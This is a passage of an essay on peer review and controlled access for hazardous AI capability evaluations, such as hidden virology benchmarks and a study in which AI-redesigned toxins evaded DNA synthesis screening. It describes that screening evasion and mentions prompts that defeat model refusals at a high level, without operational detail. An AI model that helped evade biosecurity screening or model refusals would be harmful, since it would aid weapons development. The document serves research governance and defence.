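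Permanent secrecy also removes a later check on the paper. Reviewers who accept a temporary gap in the evidence know that other researchers can run the exploit once it is public and are likely to expose an exaggerated claim. If a biological test stays secret, the confidential check during review may be the only independent one the paper ever gets. A lasting hazard is therefore a reason to show the test items to fewer people and to have those people examine them more thoroughly.

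The contrast only roughly matches the divide between computing and biology. The Screening Evasion task in ABC-Bench is closer to a software flaw, because DNA synthesis companies could update their checks. In computing, some devices never receive updates, and a prompt that defeats a downloadable model's refusals will keep working on every copy already downloaded. Venues would do better to ask authors what event would end the hazard than which field they work in.

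If no such event exists, the wording of the rule matters. The 2026 USENIX example about defences not yet deployed fits a lasting hazard poorly, because it assumes the defences will be deployed. The 2027 call's phrase, "adversarial risk", sets no time limit and could cover a test that stays secret permanently. The IEEE S&P evaluation committee would have to reject the same test.

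## Journals, redacted papers and tiered access

Long before AI conferences did, biology journals dealt with hazards that no patch can remove. They have two main ways to publish such work without its most dangerous details. In redaction, the authors leave the details out of the paper, and nobody outside the team can obtain them. In tiered access, a third party holds the details and releases them to applicants it has vetted, with closer vetting for more sensitive material. The public sees the same incomplete paper either way, but with tiered access at least some other scientists can check the work for errors.

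### Dual-use policies at Science, Nature and other journals

*Science* expects authors to share the data and code that readers need to assess and extend a paper's conclusions. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025), one of its editors, Valda Vinson, described when journals make exceptions. Intellectual property claims often fail to persuade editors, and authors who protect their code generally still share their data. Privacy can justify anonymising clinical records or hiding the location of an endangered species. Biosecurity can also justify an exception, though the release rules of machine learning venues do not mention it. Vinson said journals "don't really have a good general solution", and editors usually handle these cases one at a time. In borderline cases, they ask several experts whether to publish at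 all.

This leaves a lot to the individual editor. Kenneth Oye of MIT told the same workshop about a paper on gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. Barbara Jasny, then an editor at *Science*, had no specific policy to follow. She consulted several experts, including federal law enforcement, and decided to limit what the paper disclosed. An editor at *Nature* considered the risks of a paper on making opiates in yeast and chose not to limit what it disclosed.

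*Science* also relies on authors to flag their own work as possible dual-use research. Science Editor, a magazine for journal editors, reported in 2011 that *Science* and *PNAS* asked authors to do this and warned them that security experts might comment on the work. Editors could publish a paper unchanged, remove harmful details or add a commentary, among other options. Since 2019, according to STM's *Driving data sharing at the Science family journals*, *Science* and three sister journals have required a reporting checklist for life-science papers, with one item on dual-use research.

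The Nature Portfolio, which includes *Nature* and *Nature Machine Intelligence*, requires authors to share materials, data, code and protocols promptly and without undue qualifications as a condition of publication. Authors must tell the editors about any restrictions when they submit. If new code is central to the main claims, editors and referees can ask to see it, and the editors may decline the paper if the authors refuse. Editors can also seek advice, usually during the technical review, on any aspect of a paper that worries them, including a threat to security.

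Springer sets out similar powers for its journals in *Dual Use Research of Concern*. It may take expert advice or send a paper to a separate peer review that looks only at dual-use risk. If the risk outweighs the benefit, Springer declines the paper, and it can correct, retract or remove one it has already published. It expects this to happen "only very rarely". Where regulations apply, authors must name the authority that approved their study. These regulations mostly cover laboratory work with pathogens and toxins, so a team that tested a chatbot would usually have no approval to report.

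PLOS, a non-profit publisher, lists dual-use research among the problems for which editors may need to pause a review and contact the journal office. Its *Code Sharing Guidance* also allows editors and referees to have private access to code during review. Referees could therefore inspect sensitive code before it is public, although PLOS presents private access as a stage before public release.

Many journals have no dual-use policy. *One Study, Two Paths* describes an early survey of 400 life-science journals, in which only 7.7% of the 155 that replied had a written policy. One editor seemed to think "dual use" meant using two methods of peer review. More recently, Hurst and Bobier found a relevant policy at roughly half of the leading life-science journals but only 22% of the leading AI journals. The two surveys chose their journals differently, so they do not measure a trend. But a dangerous-capability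 paper would often go to an AI journal whose editors have no rule to apply.

Even the written policies deal mainly with whether to publish a paper. Springer's policy describes advice, refusal and retraction, but not publishing the findings while restricting the data. Publishers discussed this gap with the World Health Organization on 30 September 2025. According to WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, participants called for better management of sensitive data and code, more expertise in emerging fields and more consistent risk assessment.

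### The H5N1 influenza papers

The best-known attempt at selective sharing failed because no system existed for sharing the withheld details. In 2011, Ron Fouchier's group in the Netherlands submitted a paper to *Science* and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group in the United States submitted one to *Nature*. Both papers described changes that allowed H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details needed to repeat the work. The government would arrange for scientists with a legitimate need to receive the rest.

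That arrangement never took effect. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* explains the legal obstacle. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the US government either left fundamental research open or classified it. Classifying the papers was impractical because the groups had done the work in unclassified laboratories. Officials could restrict part of a paper only by invoking export controls. There was also no agreed list of who had a legitimate need. Health officials in countries with infected poultry had a strong claim, and many of them were outside the United States.

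The board reversed its position in March 2012 after reading revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in full within months. Lev and Samimian-Darash (2014), in *Biosecurity Policy in the US*, note that the US government issued a new oversight policy on 29 March, after months of controversy. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* lists other disputes that ended in publication, including those over the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus and the synthesis of horsepox.

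The 1985 directive limits what the government can impose. Authors and journals remained free to withhold details, and within two years a journal let its authors do so.

### Botulinum toxin and toxic molecules

In October 2013, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers from the California Department of Public Health on a botulinum toxin found in a sick infant. The team reported a new type, which it called H, but left out the toxin's gene sequence, which authors normally deposit in a public database. An editorial, *Redaction of sensitive data in the publication of dual use research*, justified the omission on the grounds that the toxin was highly lethal, an attacker could deliver it to large populations, and no countermeasure was available. It also described the journal's decision as a precedent for redaction.

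Other laboratories later studied the strain and concluded that the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. A team at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it. The supposed lack of a countermeasure had been the main reason for secrecy, but redaction made that claim harder to check, and readers couldn't have discovered the mistake from the original papers. Other scientists found the error because they obtained the bacteria and the sequence, which would never have been possible if the details had been redacted and nobody else given access.

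The risk of misuse can also persist after redaction. In 2022, *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a comment by Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and colleagues, who had used their drug-discovery software to search for toxic molecules. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that met their threshold, some similar to the nerve agent VX. They did not publish the molecules or the details of the method, so readers could not tell how many would be toxic or even possible to make.

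Ekins told the National Academies workshop that he had no training in dual-use research, had not assessed the benefits and risks, and had no oversight because he owned the company. The article went online by mistake despite reviews and attempts to censor it, and it stayed public for a month. People who wanted to use the technology for harm, including to design chemical weapons, then contacted him. He refused to help and told the workshop that he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen this. The general idea was enough to attract such people, and redaction can do little to prevent that.

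### AlphaFold 3 without its code

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 predicts the structures of proteins and of the molecules that bind to them. *Nature* published the paper in May 2024 with a description of the algorithm but no working code, despite the journal's usual policy. Scientists could use the model only through a website with a daily limit, and at first the site did not let them test most potential drugs. More than a thousand people signed a letter of protest.

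One of the referees, Roland Dunbrack, said publicly that he had asked for the code during review and not received it. *Nature* defended its decision and said its editors weigh biosecurity, among other factors, in such cases. DeepMind also had a commercial interest, since a sister company uses the technology to develop drugs. Outsiders could not tell how much each reason had contributed. In November 2024, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use, and it gives the trained weights to academics who apply.

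The later release suggests that biosecurity had not required complete secrecy. But the referees had already judged the paper without being able to run the model on proteins they chose. A journal that accepts security as a reason to withhold material from publication can still insist that referees see it.

### AI-redesigned proteins and DNA screening

The fullest precedent for tiered access is a paper by Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and several biosecurity organisations and companies, which *Science* published on 2 October 2025. They asked whether AI could disguise dangerous proteins from the software that DNA synthesis companies use to screen orders. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the team worked with four of these companies to test and improve their screening.

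The team used open-source design software to generate many variants of each of 72 natural proteins of concern, such as the toxin ricin. The variants, over 70,000 in all, had different amino acid sequences from the originals but similar predicted structures. The team translated them back into DNA sequences and submitted these to the screening software. It also scored by computer how likely each variant was to keep the original's function, so that it could compare the variants the software flagged with those most likely to be dangerous.

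In an early test, Jacob Beal of RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening programs, entered 10,000 variants of a single toxin, and his software caught almost none of them. *Preventing the next bioweapon*, an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech, explains that the program looked for long stretches that matched a known toxin, and the redesigned sequences no longer contained any. But the redesign preserved the parts that matter for the protein's structure, so Beal's team could make the software look for those.

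Updated programs then flagged about 97% of the variants that scored as most likely to work. This is a strong result, but it depends on computer predictions, because the team did not make any of the proteins.

Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues tested this assumption in a separate 2025 preprint, *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. They redesigned harmless proteins in the same way, made them in a laboratory and measured whether they still worked. They concluded that the design tools could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both kept its activity and escaped screening. Using harmless proteins let the team test how changes in sequence affected function without making a toxin. As with any proxy, the results may not carry over, because a toxin might tolerate redesign better or worse than the proteins they chose.

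The researchers handled disclosure much as computer security researchers handle a software flaw. They first presented the problem at a workshop in October 2023, where Greg McKelvey, then biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised them not to distribute their paper. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that the team spent ten months working confidentially with partners on ways to find and fix the weaknesses. The team delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted the patches.

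### What the referees saw

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because, according to *The Tech*, the team had described its study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce it. Horvitz was not surprised, because the team wanted to keep bad actors from replicating the work. The rejection shows that *Science* did not accept a security concern in place of evidence, even for a paper that reported a serious and recently patched vulnerability.

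The team then proposed tiered access, and *Science* accepted the paper with that arrangement. Horvitz thanks three of the editors, including Vinson, for accepting the approach. Neither his account nor The Tech's shows whether the referees of the final version received the restricted data and code. They may have inspected everything, or judged only the public text, knowing that other scientists could later apply for the rest.

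If the referees ran the restricted software, *Science* set a precedent for verifying part of a hazardous result before publishing it. If they did not, the journal set a precedent for accepting tiered access, which only makes later verification possible, in place of a check. A team that wants to publish a hidden AI test could cite the Wittmann paper to support restricted release, but not to prove that referees will accept results they have not seen.

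*Science* could have chosen referees with the sensitive material in mind. Vinson told the workshop that publishers are poorly placed to identify malicious actors, but that editors can consider geopolitics when choosing reviewers, to avoid sending dual-use work to people who may have links to hostile states. This is easier for an editor who selects referees individually than for a large conference, though it is much less thorough than a security check.

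### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, runs the access scheme. A researcher applies with her name, affiliation and intended use of the data. A committee of biosecurity experts decides whether she is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. If the committee approves her request, she signs an agreement that is tailored to the material and forbids disclosing it, and then receives the data.

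The material falls into several tiers, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the software that carries out the redesign. IBBIS can therefore share less with a scientist who wants to check the statistics than with one who wants to repeat the whole study. The software has to be in the most restricted tier because it could produce dangerous sequences beyond those in the data files.

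Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment whose income is meant to pay for storage and for running the scheme permanently. Horvitz modelled this on an endowed study of AI at Stanford University. Under the arrangement, another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. These provisions address a weakness in the usual promise that data are "available on request", which may fail as soon as the author changes jobs.

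The scheme also provides for declassification when the risk subsides. This is plausible for the Wittmann paper, since better screening makes the old sequences less useful to an attacker. In his account, Horvitz does not say what evidence would trigger declassification. Setting a review date and publishing the reasons for keeping each tier closed would make the provision easier to enforce.

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. Controlled access is much older and was already used by the medical repositories on which NeurIPS modelled its gated access, but it was new for a journal to accept it for material that could help an attacker. Horvitz's description gives no figures on how many scientists have applied, how many IBBIS has approved or how long a decision takes, so an outsider can judge the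 scheme's design but not how well it works.

### Who may replicate

Tiered access lets one organisation decide who can repeat a study. This is a serious drawback for science because the people most likely to find an error include rivals, critics and outsiders, whom a committee may be slow to trust. Participants at the National Academies workshop raised the practical questions of who defines a legitimate user and who maintains the infrastructure.

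A critic who suspected a mistake in the Wittmann paper would have to apply to IBBIS for access, and one of the paper's authors, Tessa Alexanian, works there. Microsoft, which employed Wittmann and Horvitz, endowed the scheme. Nothing suggests that IBBIS has treated anyone unfairly, but a journal could reduce suspicion of bias by having people with no link to the authors decide on applications, or by hearing appeals itself.

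The duty not to disclose can also make it hard to prove an error publicly. Suppose a scientist obtains the software, repeats the study and finds that a coding error inflated the results. She can probably report that the numbers are wrong, but the agreement may stop her from publishing the lines of code that prove it. Her readers would then have to trust her as they earlier trusted the authors. A scheme needs to let approved users publish disagreements and have a second approved user check them.

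Committees also tend to disagree about risk. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company, described the vetting of an earlier report on the same work, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. The people consulted on the risk of disclosure, who were not the referees for *Science*, held widely different opinions, which tracked their own tolerance for risk. Those with the lowest tolerance could have an outsized influence, because the report's writers removed information until everyone was satisfied. An access committee that needed unanimous consent would probably lean towards refusal for the same reason.

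Clearer instructions may help. Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds AI models of proteins, said his company's outside experts agreed fairly easily. The company had asked them to focus on concrete, immediate risks rather than hypothetical ones. The comparison is loose because the company chose its own experts and they were judging a different product. Still, a committee is less likely to refuse access out of general unease if it has to write down what a particular applicant could do with a particular file.

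Access rules can also be unfair to scientists at small institutes abroad, who may struggle to prove their affiliation when an equally competent applicant at a famous university can do so in a minute. Vinson suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) tries to make access decisions more consistent in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), which proposes criteria for a user's legitimacy, practices for verifying users and stricter access for riskier tools. NTI also argues that managed access, unlike a public download, creates a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

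Some workshop participants doubted that restrictions accomplish much. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University said sharing only with people who have legitimate purposes is ideal but extremely difficult in practice. She blamed some of today's ignorance about H5N1 on the barriers to research that followed the controversy. Steinn Sigurðsson, who helps run a large preprint server, argued that restrictions usually only delay the spread of information.

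The Wittmann team only needed to delay publishing its main finding, because the screening companies could use the time to update their software. Restriction is harder to justify when nobody is working on a defence, and the case for it is weak when an attacker can easily recreate the missing material. Lynda Stuart of the Fund for Science and Technology made the second point about AI models released without some of their training data, since a determined attacker could retrain them on other data.

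All these objections apply more strongly to redaction than to tiered access. When a paper is redacted, its authors control access to the data, refuse everyone, and have the most to lose if someone finds an error. If full publication is too dangerous, a committee that sometimes grants access is an improvement over redaction. The objections matter more when the data could reasonably have been published in full and an access scheme made withholding it look respectable.

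### Data levels and hidden tests

Horvitz hopes his team's framework will become a template for other fields. So far the idea seems to have spread mainly through proposals. In March 2026, Decroly, Ewbank and colleagues called in *PLOS Biology* for more active gatekeeping by funders, reviewers and journals, according to the European Biosafety Association's *Measures to strengthen international biosafety and biosecurity practices* (2026).

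Another proposal would control data before anybody writes a paper. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* proposes that governments, funders and other organisations restrict a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models dangerous. Data would be sorted into five Biosecurity Data Levels, modelled on laboratory safety levels. Most biological data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone.

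Some of the evidence for restricting the data comes from Evo 2, an AI model of DNA whose developers left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. Other researchers later trained it further on such viruses, and it became better at predicting sequences from human viruses it had not seen and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity. Leaving hazardous data out of training therefore gives limited protection while anyone can download the data and train the model on them.

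A hidden test fits these levels poorly. The levels rank data by what an AI model could learn from them, and a few hundred test items would teach a model very little biology. The danger of the VCT is that a person could learn from the answers. A scheme for tests would have to rank each part by how much it would help a human reader, as in this hypothetical division of the VCT:

| Tier | Material | Who could obtain it |
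|---|---|---|
| Open | Scores by model and topic, scoring script, account of how SecureBio wrote and filtered the questions | Anyone |
| Restricted | Questions without answers | Researchers with a verified identity and a stated purpose |
| Closely restricted | Answers and the experts' explanations | Vetted virologists who want to check the answer key |
| Most restricted | Prompts that defeat a model's refusals | Vetted teams that test or repair safeguards |

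SecureBio's current access terms are the start of a tiered access scheme, but SecureBio also built the test. If an independent body held the test, critics would not need permission from the organisation they were criticising. That body would also have to keep the questions out of AI training data, even if every applicant were harmless.

Such a body would need funding for as long as the test stayed secret. Jamie Yassif of NTI told the workshop that managed access is expensive, that academics and small companies cannot pay for it, and that governments should help. Few academic teams could match Microsoft's endowment, and sharing one custodian among many tests would be cheaper than setting one up for each paper.

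Declassification would also need a different trigger, since no patch will make the answers harmless. The custodian could release the answers with little added risk if freely downloadable models came to answer nearly all the questions correctly and without refusing, because an attacker could then get the same advice from those models.

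## What reviewers can check without the test items

Even after a venue settles who may see withheld material, its reviewers may have only the paper to judge. How much they can check then depends on which part of the result they doubt. Authors count the model's correct answers, allow for sampling error, and draw a conclusion about danger. In doing so, they assume that the items are correct and relevant to the hazard, and that their testing drew out the model's best performance.

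The table breaks this into five steps. The middle column applies when a reviewer receives a random sample of the test items, with their answers and the model's responses.

| Step | From the paper alone | From a random sample | Only from the full material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Whether counts, percentages and averages agree | Whether the scoring rule gives the right mark on those responses | Whether the total is right |
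| Sampling error | The margin, if the items are independent | Whether some items are near-copies of others | How far related items widen the margin |
| Test items | How the authors wrote and checked them | An upper limit on the share with flaws | Which items have flaws, and how much they change the score |
| Elicitation | Whether the listed methods are reasonable | Whether the model misread, refused or ran out of space | Whether a stronger attempt would raise the score, which also takes access to the model |
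| Conclusion | Whether the claim goes further than the score | Whether typical items resemble the threat in the paper | Whether the items cover the whole threat |

### The score and its margin of error

The VCT gives no partial credit, so a single run over its 322 questions must produce a whole number of correct answers. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, which matches 141 correct answers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, which matches 121. The 33.6% that SecureBio reports for Claude 3.5 Sonnet doesn't match any whole number, since 108 correct answers would give 33.5% and 109 would give 33.9%. SecureBio most likely averaged several runs, and a reviewer could check this by asking how many it used.

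Checks like this take almost no effort, but they catch only reporting errors. They would miss a scoring script that misreads answers, as one did with the stray dollar signs in Reflection AI's runs, because the totals would still add up.

The margin of error needs no test items either. For a score *p* on *n* independent items, the 95% margin is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With *p* = 0.438 and *n* = 322, the margin of error is 5.4 percentage points, so o3's score has a confidence interval from about 38.4% to 49.2%. The interval describes how much the score might have varied if SecureBio had used a different 322 questions of the same kind.

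The questions may not be independent, because a model that can answer one question about a laboratory's methods may be more likely to answer the same writer's other questions correctly. Sixty-eight virologists wrote the original pool, so the final test has nearly five questions per writer if all of them have questions in it. If results on the same writer's questions had a correlation of 0.1, the margin of error would grow to a little over six points. A reviewer can repeat this calculation for any correlation, but measuring the actual correlation requires the results for each question, grouped by writer.

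Publishing only totals also makes comparisons between models less precise. o3 leads Gemini 2.5 Pro by 6.2 points, but the margin on that difference is 7.6 points if the models are treated as having answered separate sets of questions, so the lead could be chance. Because they answered the same questions, comparing them question by question would usually be more precise. Reviewers would need only a list of each model's right and wrong marks, which reveals nothing about virology. SecureBio reports only summary statistics so that developers cannot identify particular tasks and optimise for them, but shuffling the question numbers before release would remove most of that concern.

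The margin of error depends on the score and the number of questions, not on their quality.

### Drawing a random sample of test items

A paper can describe how its authors wrote and checked their items, and the VCT's description is reassuring. But flaws get through even in much easier subjects, such as the school mathematics tested by the widely used GSM8K. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) uses expert annotations that class 88 of 997 GSM8K questions as invalid. It reports that a revision of GSM8K moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place. Anyone with a secondary education can check a GSM8K answer, whereas few people can check an answer about growing viruses.

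A reviewer who inspects a random sample can put a limit on the share of flawed items. If a share *f* of the items is flawed, the chance that *n* randomly drawn items are all sound is about (1 − *f*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *f* gives the 95% upper bound when the reviewer finds no flaw:

*f* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

Ten sound items give a bound of about 26%, and thirty give 9.5%. The reviewer would need 59 to get below 5%. If she finds one flaw among thirty, the bound rises to about 15%. (The bounds are slightly lower for a test of only 322 items, because the sample is then a noticeable part of the whole.)

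Ten items are too few to support the VCT's main comparison, in which o3 scored 43.8% and the virologists 22.1%. Suppose every flawed question credited o3 with a wrong answer and denied the virologists credit for a right one. If a reviewer found no flaws in ten questions, 26% of the test could still be flawed, and correcting those questions would cut o3's score to about 18% and erase its lead. If a reviewer found no flaws in thirty, 9.5% could still be flawed, and correcting those would lower o3's score to about 34% and raise the virologists' to about 32%. o3 would keep a narrow lead, ignoring sampling error and assuming that the virologists' subsets had the same share of flaws as the whole test. This case is deliberately harsh, but it shows that a reviewer could learn a good deal from thirty questions, less than a tenth of the test.

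Examples that the authors choose give no such bound, however many they print, because the formula assumes that every item had the same chance of selection. If 100 of the 322 questions were flawed, ten random ones would all be sound only about 2% of the time, but the authors could always find ten good ones to show. Even honest authors tend to pick examples that are clear and self-contained and, when the test is hazardous, safe to print. For the bound to hold, somebody else has to draw random question numbers after the authors have fixed the list.

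The bound also assumes that the reviewer recognises every flaw she sees. If she would notice only half of them, finding no flaws in thirty items limits the flawed share to 19% instead of 9.5%. On the VCT, recognising a flaw is difficult even for a specialist. SecureBio describes each answer as the consensus of a few virologists and concludes that individual experts are worse than expected at identifying that consensus. This is plausible, but a low human score could also mean that some answers reflect the habits of the item writer's laboratory. A virologist who disagrees with the answer key therefore cannot tell whether she or the key is wrong without the explanation behind the answer, which is among the most sensitive parts of the test.

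Reviewers can look for flawed items without reading them if they know which items many different models got right and wrong. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If a single score captures a model's ability, models that do well overall should also tend to do well on each item. An item on which the better models do worse is therefore suspicious, perhaps because its answer key is wrong. The team developed three statistics from this idea, based on how each item correlates with the other items and with the total score, and tested them on nine benchmarks. When experts inspected the items ranked as most suspicious, up to 84% had evident flaws.

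This statistical method suits a hidden test because the table of marks contains no hazardous text. It also suits the VCT, where models consistently disagreed with a few of the answers. But the statistics only flag items that an expert then has to read. No single statistic flagged every invalid question in GSM8K, and the underlying assumption can fail for a test that mixes unrelated skills. The method also needs results from many models, and the thirteen that Reflection AI ran on the VCT's text-only questions would be rather few. Grading errors are harder still to confirm, because the expert also has to read the models' responses.

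None of these statistics shows whether an item is relevant to the hazard. A reviewer who knows the field can judge that from a random sample, although a sample of thirty may miss a small group of items that matters more than the rest. A separate problem, which public substitutes share, is that a test score may not predict harm outside the test.

### Why hidden elicitation matters more for claims of absence

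A successful run can show that a model has a capability. If a model designs a piece of DNA that passes a screening check, an expert who examines the result knows the model can do this, even if a hundred other prompts failed. A failed run shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions, since a better prompt, a software tool or more attempts might have changed the outcome. A test score is therefore normally a lower bound on what the model can do, and a claim that a model lacks a capability depends on how close the evaluators came to its best performance.

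Elicitation can have a large effect on scores. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which single techniques, such as giving a model tools or prompting it to reason step by step, raised its scores enough to rival those of much larger models. A reader who does not know which techniques the evaluators tried cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or weak elicitation.

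The number of attempts is an elicitation detail that is easy to report and doesn't need to be kept secret, but its importance is easy to underestimate. A report that a model failed a task means little without it. By the same formula used for flawed items, a model that fails a task in all ten independent attempts could still have a chance of success as high as 26% per attempt. A model with a 2% chance would fail all ten attempts more than four times in five, yet someone who tried a hundred times would have an 87% chance of at least one success.

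ABC-Bench withholds the prompt for its task on evading DNA screening. It reports that models beat the median human expert on that task. Because this is a claim that models have a capability, the missing prompt weakens it only to a limited extent. However, three models refused every attempt. They may have been unwilling to do the task under that one prompt rather than unable to do it, and readers cannot judge how easily different wording would have changed the result.

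A paper claiming that a model has a capability still needs to give some elicitation details, because a prompt can give away part of the solution and a person can steer the model towards it. If o3 had received hints that the virologists did not, the comparison would be unfair. Authors can usually address this by describing the help the model had, without printing the prompt. To support a claim that a model lacks a capability, they have to show that no reasonable further step would have helped, and the most effective steps, such as a way around the model's refusals, are often the ones they want to withhold.

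Flaws in the test items also tend to make a capable model look weaker, because a wrong answer key mostly takes marks away from a model that knows the right answer. A wrong key can reward a weak model that happens to make the same mistake as the item's writer, but this should be uncommon under the VCT's all-or-nothing scoring. A team that claims its model is safe because it scored low therefore has to defend both its items and its elicitation.

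Both kinds of claim assume that the outputs are genuine. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated audits by training small neural networks to act as auditors and varying what they received. In one simulation, the auditor had to detect when a developer passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive. For estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people, data and computing power mattered more than access.

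Goyal and colleagues ran the substitution test on 1,500 small classifiers, so the result may not carry over to large language models. It does fit peer reviewers' situation, since they normally see a model's responses only as the authors report them. More transcripts would help a reviewer judge elicitation, but she would still have to trust the authors that the model produced them.

### From the score to the conclusion

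Reviewers can check most of the last step from the paper alone, because they mainly have to compare the claim with the evidence. The VCT supports the claim that o3 answers these troubleshooting questions better than most of the virologists who took the test. It gives weaker support to the claim that o3 would help a novice in a laboratory, and even weaker support to the claim that o3 makes a biological attack more likely.

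SecureBio is fairly careful in its claims about the VCT. It states that the test does not measure hazardousness as such, and when it published the results it expected later studies to examine whether AI help improves laboratory work. It also answers the objection that only someone with expertise could ask such detailed questions. It argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point where an experiment fails, and that the VCT covers the problems people get stuck on. A reviewer can assess that argument without seeing the questions, but testing it would require a study of novices.

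A reviewer can also check whether the evaluators said in advance how they would interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues give a hypothetical example of a multiple-choice test on which people with a science degree score 60%. The evaluators register beforehand that a model scoring below 60% almost certainly lacks expert-level troubleshooting skill, because the test is easier than real laboratory work, and that a score above 60% is only minor evidence of the skill. Registering the threshold shows readers that the evaluators did not choose their interpretation to fit the result, and publishing it reveals no test items. The interpretation still assumes strong elicitation, since a poorly prompted model could score below the threshold despite having the skill.

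### What documentation can replace

McCaslin and colleagues created STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They drafted it for developers' model reports and consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the human or other baseline, and the interpretation of the results. An assessor gives one point for each criterion the report satisfies and half a point for partial compliance.

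The standard is useful for papers with hidden tests because it asks for information about withheld material rather than for the material itself.

| Withheld material | What STREAM asks for | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | The number and format of the items, and one example, with sensitive parts redacted | That the other items are as good |
| Answers and scoring rules | Who wrote them, who checked them, and how the authors handled ambiguous items | That the checks caught the errors |
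| Elicitation details | Prompting methods, tools, sampling settings and resource limits | That the evaluators applied them well |
| Model outputs | Average or best scores, confidence intervals and the number of runs | That the graders marked the outputs correctly |

To get full credit for the example, authors must also say whether it is representative in difficulty and relevance to the threat. Reviewers learn more from this than from the example alone, but it is still the authors' own judgement and gives no statistical bound.

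If a detail is too sensitive to publish, authors can still meet the criterion by showing it to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and including that party's statement in the report. This is the most helpful provision for claims that a model lacks a capability, because an outsider who has seen the prompts can say whether the elicitation was strong, though readers then depend on the outsider's competence and independence.

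STREAM measures only how well authors report an evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues point out that a report could comply even if the evaluation were highly flawed, as long as readers had enough information to discover the flaws. When the test is hidden, readers often lack that information, because even a full account of how two experts checked an answer key does not reveal the errors both missed. STREAM also does not cover red-teaming or studies of how much a model helps people in practice, which need further criteria.

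*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* audited three developers' reports against STREAM. For 16 of the 23 applicable criteria, at least one report complied fully or in part. No report met the other seven, which included giving an example question, describing elicitation in full and stating what evidence would have overturned the conclusions. The last two are the details most needed to support a claim that a model lacks a capability.

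The VCT shows how much a missing explanation can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks a single answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended multiple-response format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report could have concluded that o3 was no better at virology, but the single-answer format may have been too easy to separate the models. The report did not explain this possibility, but that was not concealment, because OpenAI named the format it used and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards.

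Anthropic's report included a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons. The audit found it unclear whether they tested factual recall or the ability to plan. With so few questions, a score of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Google's report gave no human scores, so the audit added them from other sources. On those figures, Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored human experts on three tests and roughly matched them on three others. The VCT comparison favors the model, however, because the virologists took the harder format of the test and Gemini took the easier one.

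The audit covers three reports from spring 2025, all published before STREAM existed, and reporting may have changed since. The three auditors had also helped write STREAM. They reduced the risk of bias by assessing most evaluations independently, recording their reasons and inviting the companies to object. For the Gemini report, only one auditor made the initial assessment, but all three reviewed it.

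### Whether reviewers look at what they receive

Giving reviewers more material helps only if they use it. The most direct evidence on whether they do is old and comes from NeurIPS 2019. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) reports that reviewers answered 5,298 times that the authors had provided code. Reviewers said they had looked at the code in 2,255 of those cases (43%) and that it had helped with the review in 1,315 (25% of the total). When there was no code, they said 3,881 times that they wished it had been available.

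The numbers are based on what reviewers reported about themselves. NeurIPS did not expect reviewers to use code to judge papers that year, and Pineau and colleagues were pleasantly surprised that so many had looked at it. But some reviewers do not notice the code they are given, and for more than a quarter of the submissions whose authors said they had provided code, no reviewer confirmed it. No comparable count exists for test items, which take less effort to open than code but more specialist knowledge to judge.

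According to *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026), reviewers rarely have time to rebuild the software environment, run every experiment and verify every claim, even when they have the code. A study by Olszewski and colleagues, summarised in *Supporting Artifact Evaluation with LLMs* (2026), suggests how much work this would be. Of the 744 machine learning papers it covered from the four leading security conferences, 298 had artifacts. The team could run fewer than half of those artifacts, and only 20% of the repositories it tested reproduced the published results. A reviewer who tried one of the others would have learned that something was wrong, but probably not whether the fault lay with the claim or the code.

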